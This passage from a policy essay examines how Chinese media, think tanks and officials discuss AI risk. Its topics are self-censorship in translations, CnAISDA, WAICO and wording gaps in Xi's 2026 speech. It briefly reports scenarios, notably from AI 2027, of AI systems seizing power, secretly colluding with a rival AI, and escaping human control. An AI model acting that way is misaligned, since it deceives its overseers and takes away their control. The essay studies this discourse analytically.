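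- Amodei's demand that nobody sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the party has disappeared, along with his warning that it could use them to build a totalitarian state.
- So has a sentence about the possibility of a global totalitarian dictatorship.

The editing was hasty. The text still mentions "three" earlier strategies for seizing power, though only two remain, and later refers to mass surveillance as an item on the list, though that item is gone. The Longport text reads like a machine translation, so small differences in wording prove little, and at least one harmless clause, about the Fourth Amendment to the US constitution, is also missing. But chance is unlikely to explain the removal of every mention of the party from this part of the essay.

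A search for the party's name would explain most of the cuts. It doesn't fully explain why the editors removed the whole surveillance entry, which names the party only in its last sentence. They could have cut just the offending lines, as they did in the propaganda entry, so the topic of surveillance may itself have made somebody uneasy.

The passages left in are as informative as the cuts. The translation keeps the claims that China is years behind in making advanced chips and that there is no reason to help its AI industry. It also keeps two mentions of defending Taiwan, and even Amodei's suggestion that dictatorship may be an unacceptable form of government once AI is powerful enough. An official censor would surely have cut that suggestion first, so the cuts look more like the work of a hurried editor who wanted to avoid one obvious kind of trouble.

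### Fear or lack of interest?

Duff gives two reasons for attributing the edits to individual writers and editors rather than the state. Anyone in China can read the original essays, and some of the Chinese sources discuss the passages about China. The variety of the edits supports him, because an official instruction would probably have produced more uniform results. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities", while another outlet wrote about misuse of AI for seizing power without saying by whom.

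He also offers an alternative explanation, that readers of technology news care more about new AI than about geopolitics. This may explain many of the short summaries and the small number of articles on *Superintelligence Strategy*. But it doesn't fit well with the translations, or with what readers did when they could choose their own subject.

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, an analysis of nine Chinese items from April 2025, describes a thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu with more than 155,000 views. Commenters argued about competition with America and chip controls, and many complained that the AI 2027 scenario was biased against China. So the topic had an audience, and evidently people could discuss the rivalry in public, at least while defending China.

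The nine items vary roughly as we would expect if authors were judging the risk for themselves. AI Era's article, which also ran on Sina Finance and in the state-controlled outlet The Paper, removed every Chinese element from its timeline. A little-read blog post kept the race, the theft of an American model and even Taiwan, under a title that called it science fiction. Another blogger included similar material but called China "East Big" (东大), though he may have been writing from abroad.

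However, omissions are easy to overinterpret. One of the nine items is a 46-minute excerpt from a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors. It stops before the sections on China and on AI systems with the wrong goals, and the analysis treats this as a sign of censorship. But it also stops before a section on whether superintelligence can transform science, so the person who uploaded it may have grown tired of subtitling.

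Writers also copy from one another. Several items make the same mistake as AI Era's headline, calling the 71-page scenario a "76-page" document. If they copied the page count, they may have copied the omissions too. Ten articles that omit China could then reflect self-censorship by one editor and copying by nine writers who didn't notice the omission.

*In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) compares how often survey respondents avoid answering questions about their government with how often they avoid other political questions. The second rate is a baseline for how often people would avoid a question anyway. A similar study of Chinese articles about Amodei's essay would count how many leave out bioweapons or unemployment, which are as prominent in the essay as China. Duff reports no such count, so there is no baseline for his 18%.

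### How researchers measure hidden opinions

A list experiment estimates how many people hold an opinion without asking any of them to admit it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, and each person says how many they agree with, but not which ones. The second group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership", and also gives only a number.

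Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with the same number of harmless statements on average. Any difference between their averages must come from the extra, sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 70% of people agree with the sensitive one. The method fails for anyone who agrees with all four statements or with none, because the count reveals their answer. Researchers therefore pick harmless statements so that few people would accept all of them or reject them all.

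In *Support for government in China*, the anthropologist Jason Hickel compares several Chinese list experiments, including one that Carter, Carter and Schick published in 2024. The three researchers surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 in November, matching the sample to the census by age, gender, income and province. They asked the same questions directly and in list form. In June, 94% of respondents said directly that they supported Xi, but the list estimate was between 65% and 70%. Support for China's system of government was 86% when people were asked directly and just over half in list form.

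When asked directly, only 8% of people who said they wouldn't protest against the government gave fear of the consequences as their reason. When the question was in list form, nearly 40% of all respondents agreed that fear of repression would keep them from protesting. Across the questions, direct answers overstated support for the regime by an average of 28.5 percentage points (25.5 in the paper's conclusion). Both figures are far above the 14-point average in an earlier review of 21 studies of authoritarian countries.

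Other experiments found gaps of different sizes. *Making the List* notes that the earliest, from 2012–13, found a gap of only four points. Carter and colleagues think its design gave respondents too little anonymity. Interviewers were in the room, and some of the harmless statements concerned facts that others could check, such as attending a weekly sports match. Interviewers in such surveys have also seen people count items on their fingers. Later experiments in Hickel's comparison estimated trust in or support for national leaders and the central government at between 62% and 77%. It seems safe to say that many people in China hide political opinions from pollsters, but that a majority still support the leadership.

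The method can't be used on the people who write about AI risk, because there are too few of them. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error with 1,000 respondents in each group is about 8 percentage points either way. With 25 in each group, it is about 50 points, too wide to be useful.

In the list answers, party members supported the regime about 10 points more than other people did, and university graduates were also more supportive than people with little schooling. These results don't justify assuming that every think-tank author is a secret dissident, and a professor who belongs to the party and praises its AI policy may well be sincere.

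### What is known about scholars

Direct evidence on researchers inside China is scarce. Jiang, in a book chapter on ideological control in universities, notes this gap and tries to narrow it by interviewing ten professors in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Their accounts can describe how the pressure works, but the sample is too small to show how common self-censorship is. The chapter also describes how the party uses student informants to watch teachers, so lecturers have to consider being reported by their students as well as the censor.

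The numbers are better for foreigners who study China. The College Fix's *China scholars agree self-censorship is a problem in the China field* reports on a survey by Sheena Chestnut Greitens and Rory Truex. Chinese officials had invited 9% of the scholars to "tea", a euphemism for a warning, and had refused visas to 5%. These experiences are rare, but most researchers choose their words carefully, and what counts as "sensitive" remains "blurry" to them.

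*Research Constraints and Scholarly Response*, a March 2025 survey of 362 China scholars in Japan, found a similar pattern. About 27% had met obstacles in their research, and 22% had encountered censorship. But 43% considered political sensitivity when advising graduate students, so caution extended well beyond the scholars who had met obstacles themselves.

Foreign scholars usually have employers that Beijing doesn't control. Their Chinese colleagues have more to lose and are probably more careful, though they may also know the limits better. None of these surveys asked about AI.

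### Risks that Chinese authors discuss freely

Loss of control over AI is plainly a permitted subject, and AI Era's editors evidently considered it safer to print than the name of a fictional Chinese company. Their version of *AI 2027* removed China but kept an AI system that consolidates its power in December 2027, when humans have only months left to control their future.

Senior Chinese scientists discuss the risks of AI too. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a 2021 paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In it, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and six other researchers listed models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that people can't control. In 2022 Zhang Bo of Tsinghua told the Wuzhen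 internet conference that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary. He was talking about the neural networks of the day, so he was criticizing existing technology as well as warning about the future.

Experts could cite official support for such warnings even before the Politburo's April 2025 study session. Xi and three senior advisers edited a study guide on the party's 2024 Third Plenum, a major policy meeting. The guide links AI safety to national security and tells readers to take AI safety seriously (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

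Many other dangers are open to discussion. Wallstreetcn kept Amodei's long passages on biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass unemployment. Zhang has warned about deepfake fraud and biased algorithms. Chen Yun's *AI 时代的数智治理*, a 2025 article in a mainland science journal, discusses job losses, human alienation and "technological feudalism". It also weighs the case for accelerating AI against that for first making sure that superintelligent systems share human aims.

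### Risks that tend to go missing

The clearest omission is misuse of AI by the party-state itself. Chen Yixin's essay and Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong's article on ChatGPT present the state as the victim of misuse or the protector against it. General statements about dictators can be published, as the Wallstreetcn translation shows, but not the claim that China's rulers are an example.

Surveillance follows much the same pattern, except that Chinese authors write openly about controlling what AI systems say and treat it as protection. According to another commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), *anquan* also covers "content security" for politically sensitive topics. Such controls appear as safeguards in a Chinese policy paper, even though a foreign critic might list them among the dangers of AI.

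Discussion of concentrated power is only partly missing. Authors can criticise companies, and Wallstreetcn kept Amodei's warnings about trillion-dollar fortunes and about AI firms that might brainwash their users. Chen Yun's "technological feudalism" also suggests a complaint about private power. But none of the mainland texts discussed here analyses how AI might make the party impossible to remove.

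Coverage of military AI is similarly divided. The translation kept Amodei's description of drone armies that could defeat any military and suppress dissent at home, but none of these texts examines how a Chinese weapon might malfunction or start a war by accident. Self-censorship may not be the main reason for this omission. Think tanks need permission to publish findings that touch on national security, so the omission could easily have been ordered, and the necessary facts are probably secret.

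Of the topics that self-censorship may remove, failures by Chinese regulators are the most doubtful. The public debate over the 2023 rules on generative AI and Weng Chunlu's article on an AI "Chernobyl" show that authors can call rules impractical or incomplete. But there seems to be no public account of how a named agency's mistake allowed an AI system to cause serious harm.

A scientist in Beijing can warn that AI may one day disobey humanity, but it is riskier to write that a Chinese system might disobey the party. In *AI 2027*, a Chinese AI system betrays the party and secretly negotiates with its American counterpart. Chinese media often softened or removed this part of the story but kept the general idea of machines escaping human control.

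## Writing for foreign readers

Chinese experts who warn foreigners about AI escaping human control are discussing a subject that is politically safe in China. They are also making China heard in international debates, as the party asks think tanks to do. Their warnings can therefore be useful to Beijing whether or not the experts believe them.

### What the party wants from think tanks abroad

The party seeks what it calls "discourse power" (话语权), the ability to set the topics, norms and language of international debate. Xi has urged all Chinese actors to build it by "telling China's story well" (讲好中国故事). According to Grünberg and Stec, the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the party body that directs foreign policy, issues coordinating instructions that filter down to think tanks. Since 2013, Chinese institutions have set up or helped set up more than a dozen international networks and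 forums for think tanks.

The same expectations apply to unofficial talks between countries, which are called Track 1.5 when some officials attend and Track 2 when none do. Grünberg and Stec write that Chinese participants in both have to keep to Beijing's official positions. Participants sometimes recite these positions, but more often they promote a broader story that agrees with them and adjust it to the audience. Europeans, for example, hear less about Xi Jinping Thought than people in developing countries do. The meetings seldom produce a public record, so outsiders mostly have to rely on participants' anecdotes to judge how scripted they are.

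At a seminar in Beijing in October 2023, prominent scholars complained that it had become hard to get approval for foreign travel and meetings, and that once abroad they had to stay so close to official messages that they struggled to persuade anyone. This suggests that at least some of them have a private version of the message that they think would be more persuasive.

Grünberg and Stec present four think tanks as examples of different roles:

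- The State Council's Development Research Center advises leaders on the economy and society. It has worked with the World Bank for years, and foreigners generally respect its reports.
- The Chongyang Institute at Renmin University mainly explains China's policies to the Chinese public, though it also hosts many foreign guests. Its dean, Wang Wen, wrote a column for the nationalist newspaper *Global Times* until 2022.
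- The China Institute of International Studies advises the foreign ministry. Its English website lags years behind the Chinese one.
- The Center for China and Globalization (CCG) acts as an unofficial diplomat. It can try out an idea on foreigners without committing Beijing to it.

CCG calls itself independent, but until 2021 its founder, Wang Huiyao, sat on the council of an association guided by the party's United Front Work Department, which cultivates influential people outside the party. Grünberg and Stec treat this only as a possible link, and CCG responded to their study by saying it is neither a government nor a party body. Even if CCG is right, the comparison with the foreign ministry's institute shows that a think tank's visibility abroad is a poor measure of its influence in Beijing, because the institute has much better access to decision-makers but puts less effort into addressing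 foreigners.

The study also sorts think tanks' messages to foreigners into three kinds. Some contest the American-led order, some promote Chinese initiatives as a better alternative, and some try to deter other countries from crossing Beijing's red lines, for example on Taiwan. Grünberg and Stec illustrate each kind with two quotations from 2022 and 2023, but they don't measure how common each is, and none of the quotations concerns AI. The first two kinds are easy to find in Chinese writing on AI governance, as complaints about American restrictions and praise for Chinese proposals. Deterrence is much rarer there, probably because Beijing wants foreigners to keep talking about AI safety.

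### CnAISDA, China's voice on AI safety

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the most important example of an expert body that addresses foreign audiences. It launched in February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Some sources misdate the launch, perhaps because the association had forerunners with similar names. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and three months later he showed the United Nations a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

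CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. A less obvious member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry, as CAICT does, but has little record in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration or represent industrial development among the many people who worry about safety.

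A study conducted in mid-2025 found that CnAISDA had no staff, research team or budget of its own. It used Tsinghua's address and telephone number, and its website was only in English. Britain's AI safety institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. Some of CnAISDA's members test AI models, but CnAISDA itself did not.

After Shanghai's World AI Conference that July, the same three researchers wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA mainly represented China in international discussions and that its resources had not improved. By then, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had publicly confirmed that the government backed CnAISDA. At the conference, CnAISDA hosted what Concordia AI's *Special Edition* calls the first plenary there to focus on AI safety. At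 that session, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

There is much less evidence about 2026. Tsinghua University reported on a workshop that drew more than 70 people, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, India and other countries, and science officials from foreign embassies. It said that CnAISDA would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation" and promote safety standards. CnAISDA may now do technical work itself, or the statement may just describe what its members do. There is no known evidence that CnAISDA has a separate budget, permanent staff or power over Chinese AI companies.

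The founding text is more ambitious than the organisation. CnAISDA's founders handed out its six proposals in Paris in English and Chinese. Under these proposals, scientists and governments would agree on "risks and red lines", and the world would be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or running. The proposals refer openly to AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and the Chinese version has the same phrase (灾难性或生存性风险).

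The two versions differ over what to do about such systems. In English, the founders want to "set early warning thresholds" for them, whereas in Chinese they want only to give early warning (进行预警). A threshold is more demanding because somebody has to decide in advance which test result is too dangerous. In English, the founders also pledge to combat "the manipulation of public opinion", while the Chinese version mentions only making and spreading false information. These differences could be deliberate, or a translator may have polished a hurried draft.

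### A front or a foothold?

Much of this evidence fits the view that CnAISDA is a diplomatic front. An organisation that meant to change how Chinese companies build AI would need a Chinese website before an English one. In 2024 the party's Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety, and many observers expected an institute that would test models, but the result was a platform for meeting foreigners. The name also changes with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Fu Ying, who presented CnAISDA to the world in Paris and in the *South China Morning Post*, is a former vice foreign minister.

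The history of CnAISDA suggests that experts had to push for its creation. After Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes in November 2023, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the Chinese equivalent, and some put up websites claiming the role. Official approval took more than a year. If the leadership had only wanted an institute to show foreigners, it could have opened one faster. The competition is weaker evidence that the researchers were concerned about AI, because researchers also compete for status and access to leaders.

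The founders' choice of subject is more telling. By early 2025 foreign governments were losing interest in catastrophic risk. France and India had both announced safety institutes that January without discussing whether people might lose control of advanced AI. At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". If CnAISDA had been designed only to please foreign governments, its founders could have left out existential risk, but they wrote about it. They may instead have been trying to impress foreign scientists, many of whom still cared about it.

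Some of the founders had made the same case at home. Xue Lan, for instance, chaired a government advisory body that in 2021 published ethical norms for AI, including the principle that people must always keep control of it. That was before ChatGPT and the international debate that CnAISDA later joined.

The leadership and the experts could easily have wanted CnAISDA for different reasons. Leaders got to take part in discussions that mattered to them, and the experts got official standing for a cause they had promoted for years. Singer and colleagues hold roughly this view, and it seems the most likely one. However, they base much of it on interviews, and people who build an institution have good reason to stress their own conviction.

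### The official diplomacy

CnAISDA is a small part of a larger campaign. In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first AI safety summit, Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative. In the Foreign Ministry's Chinese text, China asks countries to give development and security equal weight and to respect the sovereignty of the countries they supply with AI. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' social systems. It submitted the Initiative again to a UN panel that met in Geneva in November 2025, so the Initiative remains a basic text.

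The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Concordia AI found detailed safety proposals in it but no clear account of who would carry them out. Geopolitechs reported that Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, at the same conference.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) took a year to set up. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among them. WAICO is outside the UN system, though its members pledge to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended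 the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks Beijing wants WAICO to compete with the United States over AI governance and draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She gave this view in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the 2026 conference. She considers the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts at such organisations, but wants to see a broader range of countries join before she calls it a success.

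The day after the signing, Xi addressed the conference in person. He said that AI must stay "always under human control" and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In the same passage he objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint Chinese officials usually aim at American technology restrictions.

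Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS writes in the DigiChina forum that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically over AI. At a Politburo study session in January, he had raised the danger for future technologies in general. She doubts this shows that he shares the concerns of foreign safety researchers. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi did distinguish "inherent" from "secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险), which might mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as their misuse. But an essay in the party's main theoretical journal the day before had used "human control" in a broader sense that included preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI.

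Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another contributor, sees a modest but real change. Leaders used to mention safety briefly or leave it to the end of their remarks, but Xi gave it a prominent place. Lu connects this with the progress of Chinese models, which now come close to the best American ones. A country that wants to lead on AI has to show it understands other countries' worries, and it also has more dangerous technology of its own to worry about. Lu leaves open whether Beijing's new tone is strategic or opportunistic.

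Most of the speech was about growth and help for poorer countries. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also listed China's contributions to AI governance, from the 2023 Initiative to WAICO, without mentioning CnAISDA. The omission gives some idea of CnAISDA's rank, but it doesn't mean that CnAISDA has lost official support, because the list covers the government's own diplomacy.

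### Arguments that match

Some experts write for foreigners in terms very close to these official texts. For example, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wrote *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* (Jiang, 2025), an English article for *Beijing Review* that supported the UN as the main channel for AI governance, open-source AI, and cooperation with developing countries on computing power. Xi's speech ten months later included the first two points and help for developing countries. Fudan introduced the article to Chinese readers as an account of how China contributes its "wisdom and solutions".

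Yao Xu, Jiang's colleague at Fudan, works even closer to the official agenda. He and his team wrote Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report for a forum at the 2026 conference. The report takes the Action Plan as its starting point and exists in English and Chinese. Three days after Xi's speech, Yao was among those explaining it on state television, in CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026).

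State media can follow a leader's wording closely. Xi had asked four questions, beginning with how to get along with thinking machines. Two weeks later, the China Daily opinion article *Charting an inclusive, open and secure path for global AI governance* (2026) repeated all four in the same order with slight changes, such as "coexist with" for "get along with". Such an article is good evidence of which phrases officials want in circulation, but almost no evidence of what its author thinks.

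Fu Ying's defence of open-source AI is harder to judge. Writing about CnAISDA's launch, she disagreed with the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who fears that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. She granted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that outsiders can find their faults more easily. Her argument suits China, whose companies make many of the leading open models, and Xi has since encouraged open source. It is also a respectable argument that many Western engineers would accept. Its usefulness to Beijing doesn't make her wrong, but it is a reason to look for what she leaves out.

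Officials can also adopt what experts have said. Fu's centre at Tsinghua, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), has held 14 Track 2 dialogues on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019. The two sides have each published three reports on AI terms, which suggests how much of the work is finding out what the other side means. In June 2026 CISS published a collection of essays in Chinese and English, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Its introduction welcomes the agreement Xi and President Trump reached in May to begin government talks on AI.

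One of the essays predates that agreement. In the Chinese version, Xiao Qian refers to Trump's visit to Beijing as upcoming and complains that most public attention is on tariffs, trade and semiconductors. Xiao argues that the two countries shouldn't neglect cooperation on AI safety. The presidents then agreed to talk about AI. Xiao may have influenced the decision, or may have heard what officials were planning. Either way, this essay is more informative than one that praises the talks afterwards.

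### The same document in two languages

Foreigners who rely on official English translations can miss changes that the translators made. The most systematic evidence comes from Mokry (2022), *What is Lost in Translation?*, a research note in *Foreign Policy Analysis*. Mokry compared selected passages from 91 Chinese foreign-policy speeches and documents from 2013 to 2019 with their official English translations. She chose passages on how the government sees the world, what it wants and how it plans to get it.

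She sorted the differences into three types. Minor differences leave the meaning unchanged. A difference in degree makes the same point more strongly or weakly, as when "push forward the establishment of" a shared future becomes "build". A substantive difference changes or removes content. For example, the Chinese text of a 2016 speech by Xi to the G20 has a detailed description of problems in the international environment that the English lacks.

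More than half of the documents contained some difference, and almost half contained a difference of degree or substance. 91% of the substantive differences and 68% of the differences in degree changed the intentions a reader would attribute to China. In 70% of the substantive cases, the Chinese version showed more ambition to depart from existing international rules. For instance, the Chinese version of the report to the 2017 party congress refers to speeding up the transformation of global governance, while the English version says only that China has encouraged its evolution.

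These figures cover foreign policy in general and predate the current debate about AI, so they can't be applied directly to AI documents. They also don't show why the versions differ. The foreign ministry's translators are highly trained, which makes careless errors less likely, but UTS's *‘Translators and traitors’* notes that the ministry's translations vary in quality and may change the message by accident. Mokry has since stressed that the core policy aims survive translation, according to MultiLingual's *Beijing English Translations Spark Diplomatic Debate*, so readers shouldn't conclude that the English versions are meant to hide them.

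Checking is easy with machine translation. Mokry ran the Chinese texts through Google Translate and DeepL, and the output showed every difference in degree she had found and about 95% to 97% of the substantive ones.

Xi's July 2026 speech makes a convenient test, because a government website in Yunnan province printed the Chinese and the official English side by side. Four phrases from Xi show the range:

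| Chinese | Close translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 坚持发展和安全并重 | gives equal weight to development and security | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | safe (or secure), reliable and controllable | "safe, secure and controllable" |
| 源源不断贡献中国方案 | steadily contributes Chinese solutions | "contributing steadily to the global AI governance" |
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | the more promptly we must improve measures against loss of control | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |

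The change in the first row matters most. The Chinese version ranks safety equal with development, which a Chinese official may take as a warning not to let safety slow development. The English version replaces this balance with a statement that China puts great emphasis on safety. In the second row, the translators used two English words for *anquan* and dropped "reliable". The English in the third row drops "Chinese solutions", which fits Mokry's finding that Chinese versions put more emphasis on China's role in solving the world's problems.

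The warning about loss of control, however, is in both versions. It is slightly stronger in Chinese, where Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly these measures must improve. So the speech doesn't support the suspicion that Beijing talks about runaway AI only in English. It does suggest that China appears somewhat more safety-minded to foreign readers than to domestic ones, mainly because the competing goal is less visible to them.

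### Useful and sincere

A warning can serve Chinese diplomacy and still be sincere. In April 2026, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, both of Tsinghua, met Bengio and other scientists in London. They signed a statement that groups with little technical skill might, within a year, gain some of the cyberattack methods now limited to states. The statement calls for countries to work together, as Beijing does. But Tsinghua's news page also carried the warning in Chinese the following month, and Yao has warned audiences in China about AI for years.

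Grünberg and Stec warn that the authorities may also shape messages that appear only in China, so even publication in Chinese isn't conclusive. They mention an old tactic called "small criticism, big help" (小骂大帮忙), in which a friendly critic finds minor faults so that people will believe him on larger matters.

An expert's position reveals more about what they believe when Beijing would find it inconvenient. Calling for international cooperation carries no political risk for a Chinese author. A Chinese author who called for limits on the release of powerful open models would be arguing against an export success that Xi has personally endorsed. A warning is also better evidence of an author's views if they keep making it after foreign governments have stopped asking about it.

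If CnAISDA is mainly a diplomatic front, its activity should cluster around summits and visiting delegations, as most of its visible activity has so far. If the worried experts are gaining influence, CnAISDA or its members should get a budget for safety work, publish more of that work in Chinese, and eventually have some say over which Chinese models are safe to release.

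## Reading the text: authority, placement, wording and audience

Specialists in Chinese politics have read official texts closely for decades, mostly because they had little else to go on. Their methods also work on writing about AI, with some adjustment. A reader ranks the source, notes where a passage appears in the document, compares the wording with earlier texts and works out the intended audience. With enough documents, the reader can also analyze them quantitatively. Each step can mislead, especially when used alone.

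### Rank the source

The usual scale comes from studies of Chinese foreign policy. Michael Swaine, an American specialist who used it in a series of articles for the *China Leadership Monitor*, divided Chinese sources into three levels:

- **Authoritative** sources state the leadership's position. They include top leaders' speeches, Central Committee decisions and formal government statements. Editorials in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, also count, as do articles by its unnamed staff commentator.
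- **Quasi-authoritative** sources reflect official thinking without committing the leadership. The standard example is a *People's Daily* article under a collective pen name such as Zhong Sheng (钟声), which the paper uses for international affairs.
- **Non-authoritative** sources are articles that scholars, journalists or officers sign as individuals, even in a party newspaper.

Paul Godwin and Alice Miller used a finer version of this ranking in *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), a study of how Beijing signals that it may use force. They looked at China's wars and border clashes with the United States (in Korea), India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, and found that Beijing issued warnings through a hierarchy of protests, press commentary and leaders' statements. A familiar threat from a more senior source could therefore be more serious than a new threat from a minor one.

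On this scale, Xi's July 2026 speech on AI is authoritative. Xinhua's commentary on the speech's risk passage, signed by four reporters, is closer to the middle and mostly repeats what Xi said. Zeng Yi, the Tsinghua centres and CAICT are at the bottom, however eminent they are. They still matter, since CAICT's staff help to draft regulations.

The authority of a *People's Daily* article depends on what kind of commentary it is. In June 2026 the paper ran an opinion article on AI and national security that quoted a warning Xi had given in 2018. The paper's website lists more than a dozen kinds of commentary, with editorials (社论) and staff commentator articles (本报评论员) at the top, and this article was neither. A foreign report that "the *People's Daily* warns" of something may be treating a guest author's opinion as if it had the authority of the Central Committee.

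### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin's essay of 13 September 2026 is a good example of a high-ranking domestic source. He signed it as Minister of State Security and secretary of the ministry's party committee, so it commits the ministry in a way that a post on its WeChat account does not. Cai, a reporter for the *South China Morning Post*, described one such post, which listed data leaks, cyberattacks and data manipulation among the risks of AI. Chen's essay covers more ground. The finance portal JRJ reprinted his six risks in Chinese:

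1. Hostile forces can use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply, which threatens political security.
2. AI is changing cyberattack and defence. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which AI fights AI.
3. Foreign spies can gather more data, and Chinese users leak it by giving sensitive information to foreign AI products. Open-source agents such as "Lobster" (龙虾), a craze in the first half of 2026, can also let outsiders take control of a device.
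4. Some countries use export controls, closed models and a hold on technical standards to keep others behind.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions disrupt social governance, and the law can't keep up.
6. AI is changing warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

On the second item, China Daily's English report kept the warning about cyberattacks but left out the names of the American models.

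The list looks less specific to AI when compared with an essay Chen published five months earlier in *Qiushi*, the party's top theory journal. According to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026), that essay also named six threats to the country: foreign-backed subversion, hegemonic coercion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. At least three of the AI risks are these same threats with AI added. The ministry seems to have asked how AI affects the dangers it already handles.

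People losing control of AI isn't among the six. Chen is very unlikely to have thought the subject was forbidden, because Xi had raised it in public two months before. The omission is therefore fair evidence that loss of control is not one of his ministry's main concerns, but poor evidence about the rest of the party-state. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a CAC official, had listed five AI risks at a press conference. The keywords of 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), a news report on the event, include "loss of control" (失控), which suggests that she mentioned it. The day after Chen's essay appeared, a standards committee under the CAC published a document that devotes a principle to preventing loss of control.

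The timing of Chen's article is also weak evidence that he was reacting suddenly to the news. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) describes an article he wrote for a CAC magazine in September 2025. *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure* (Liu) reports on an earlier one in the CAC's official journal, in which he had already warned of AI-driven "cognitive warfare". The CAC holds a national cybersecurity week every September, so an essay from the security minister at that time of year is probably routine.

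A senior official's sentences are not all equally informative. In Cowhig's translation, Chen begins with eight aspects of Xi's statements on AI, starting with AI's strategic importance. Those passages carry Xi's authority, but any minister could have written them. Chen's own contribution is in the list of risks and the proposals that follow it.

The scale fits AI less well than diplomacy. In a foreign crisis one ministry usually controls the wording, whereas several agencies compete over AI and each has its own list of dangers. Technical documents are also hard to place on it, because they have no clear speaker. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls one non-binding standards document "the first authoritative discussion" of the risks of openly released models. The document was the most official discussion so far, but it was not authoritative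 in Swaine's sense, because it did not state the leadership's position.

### Look at the neighbours

In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum adopted a long decision on economic and social policy, with one clause on AI safety. The official English translation is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, translates it more directly as "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". "Oversight" could mean little more than monitoring companies, while "regulation" suggests rules and penalties. The Chinese word, *jianguan* (监管), covers both. Both translations use "safety" for *anquan*, which can also mean "security".

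The clause doesn't name any dangers, so Sheehan looked at the text around it. The clause appears in the decision's national security section, under "public security governance". The same subsection covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and monitoring for biological hazards. A separate section covers content from generative AI. Sheehan concludes "with confidence" that the clause isn't about politically unwelcome content. He also thinks the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics.

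His first conclusion is stronger than his second. The clause comes immediately after a call to strengthen the cybersecurity system, not after an item on disasters or disease. *智启新潮护安澜*, a review of China's cybersecurity work published in the CAC's magazine in September 2026, quotes the two clauses together and counts both among new tasks "in the field of cybersecurity" (网络安全领域). On that reading, the clause belongs to the CAC's own field. The text allows this reading, although the CAC has an obvious interest in it.

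The drafters of the 2024 decision may also have taken the order of topics from an existing list. The same review quotes a Politburo meeting of November 2021 that called for better governance of biosecurity, cybersecurity, data security and AI security. The 2024 decision takes up biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI in the same order. If the drafters did follow an earlier list, the clause's position is weak evidence of what the leaders feared in 2024.

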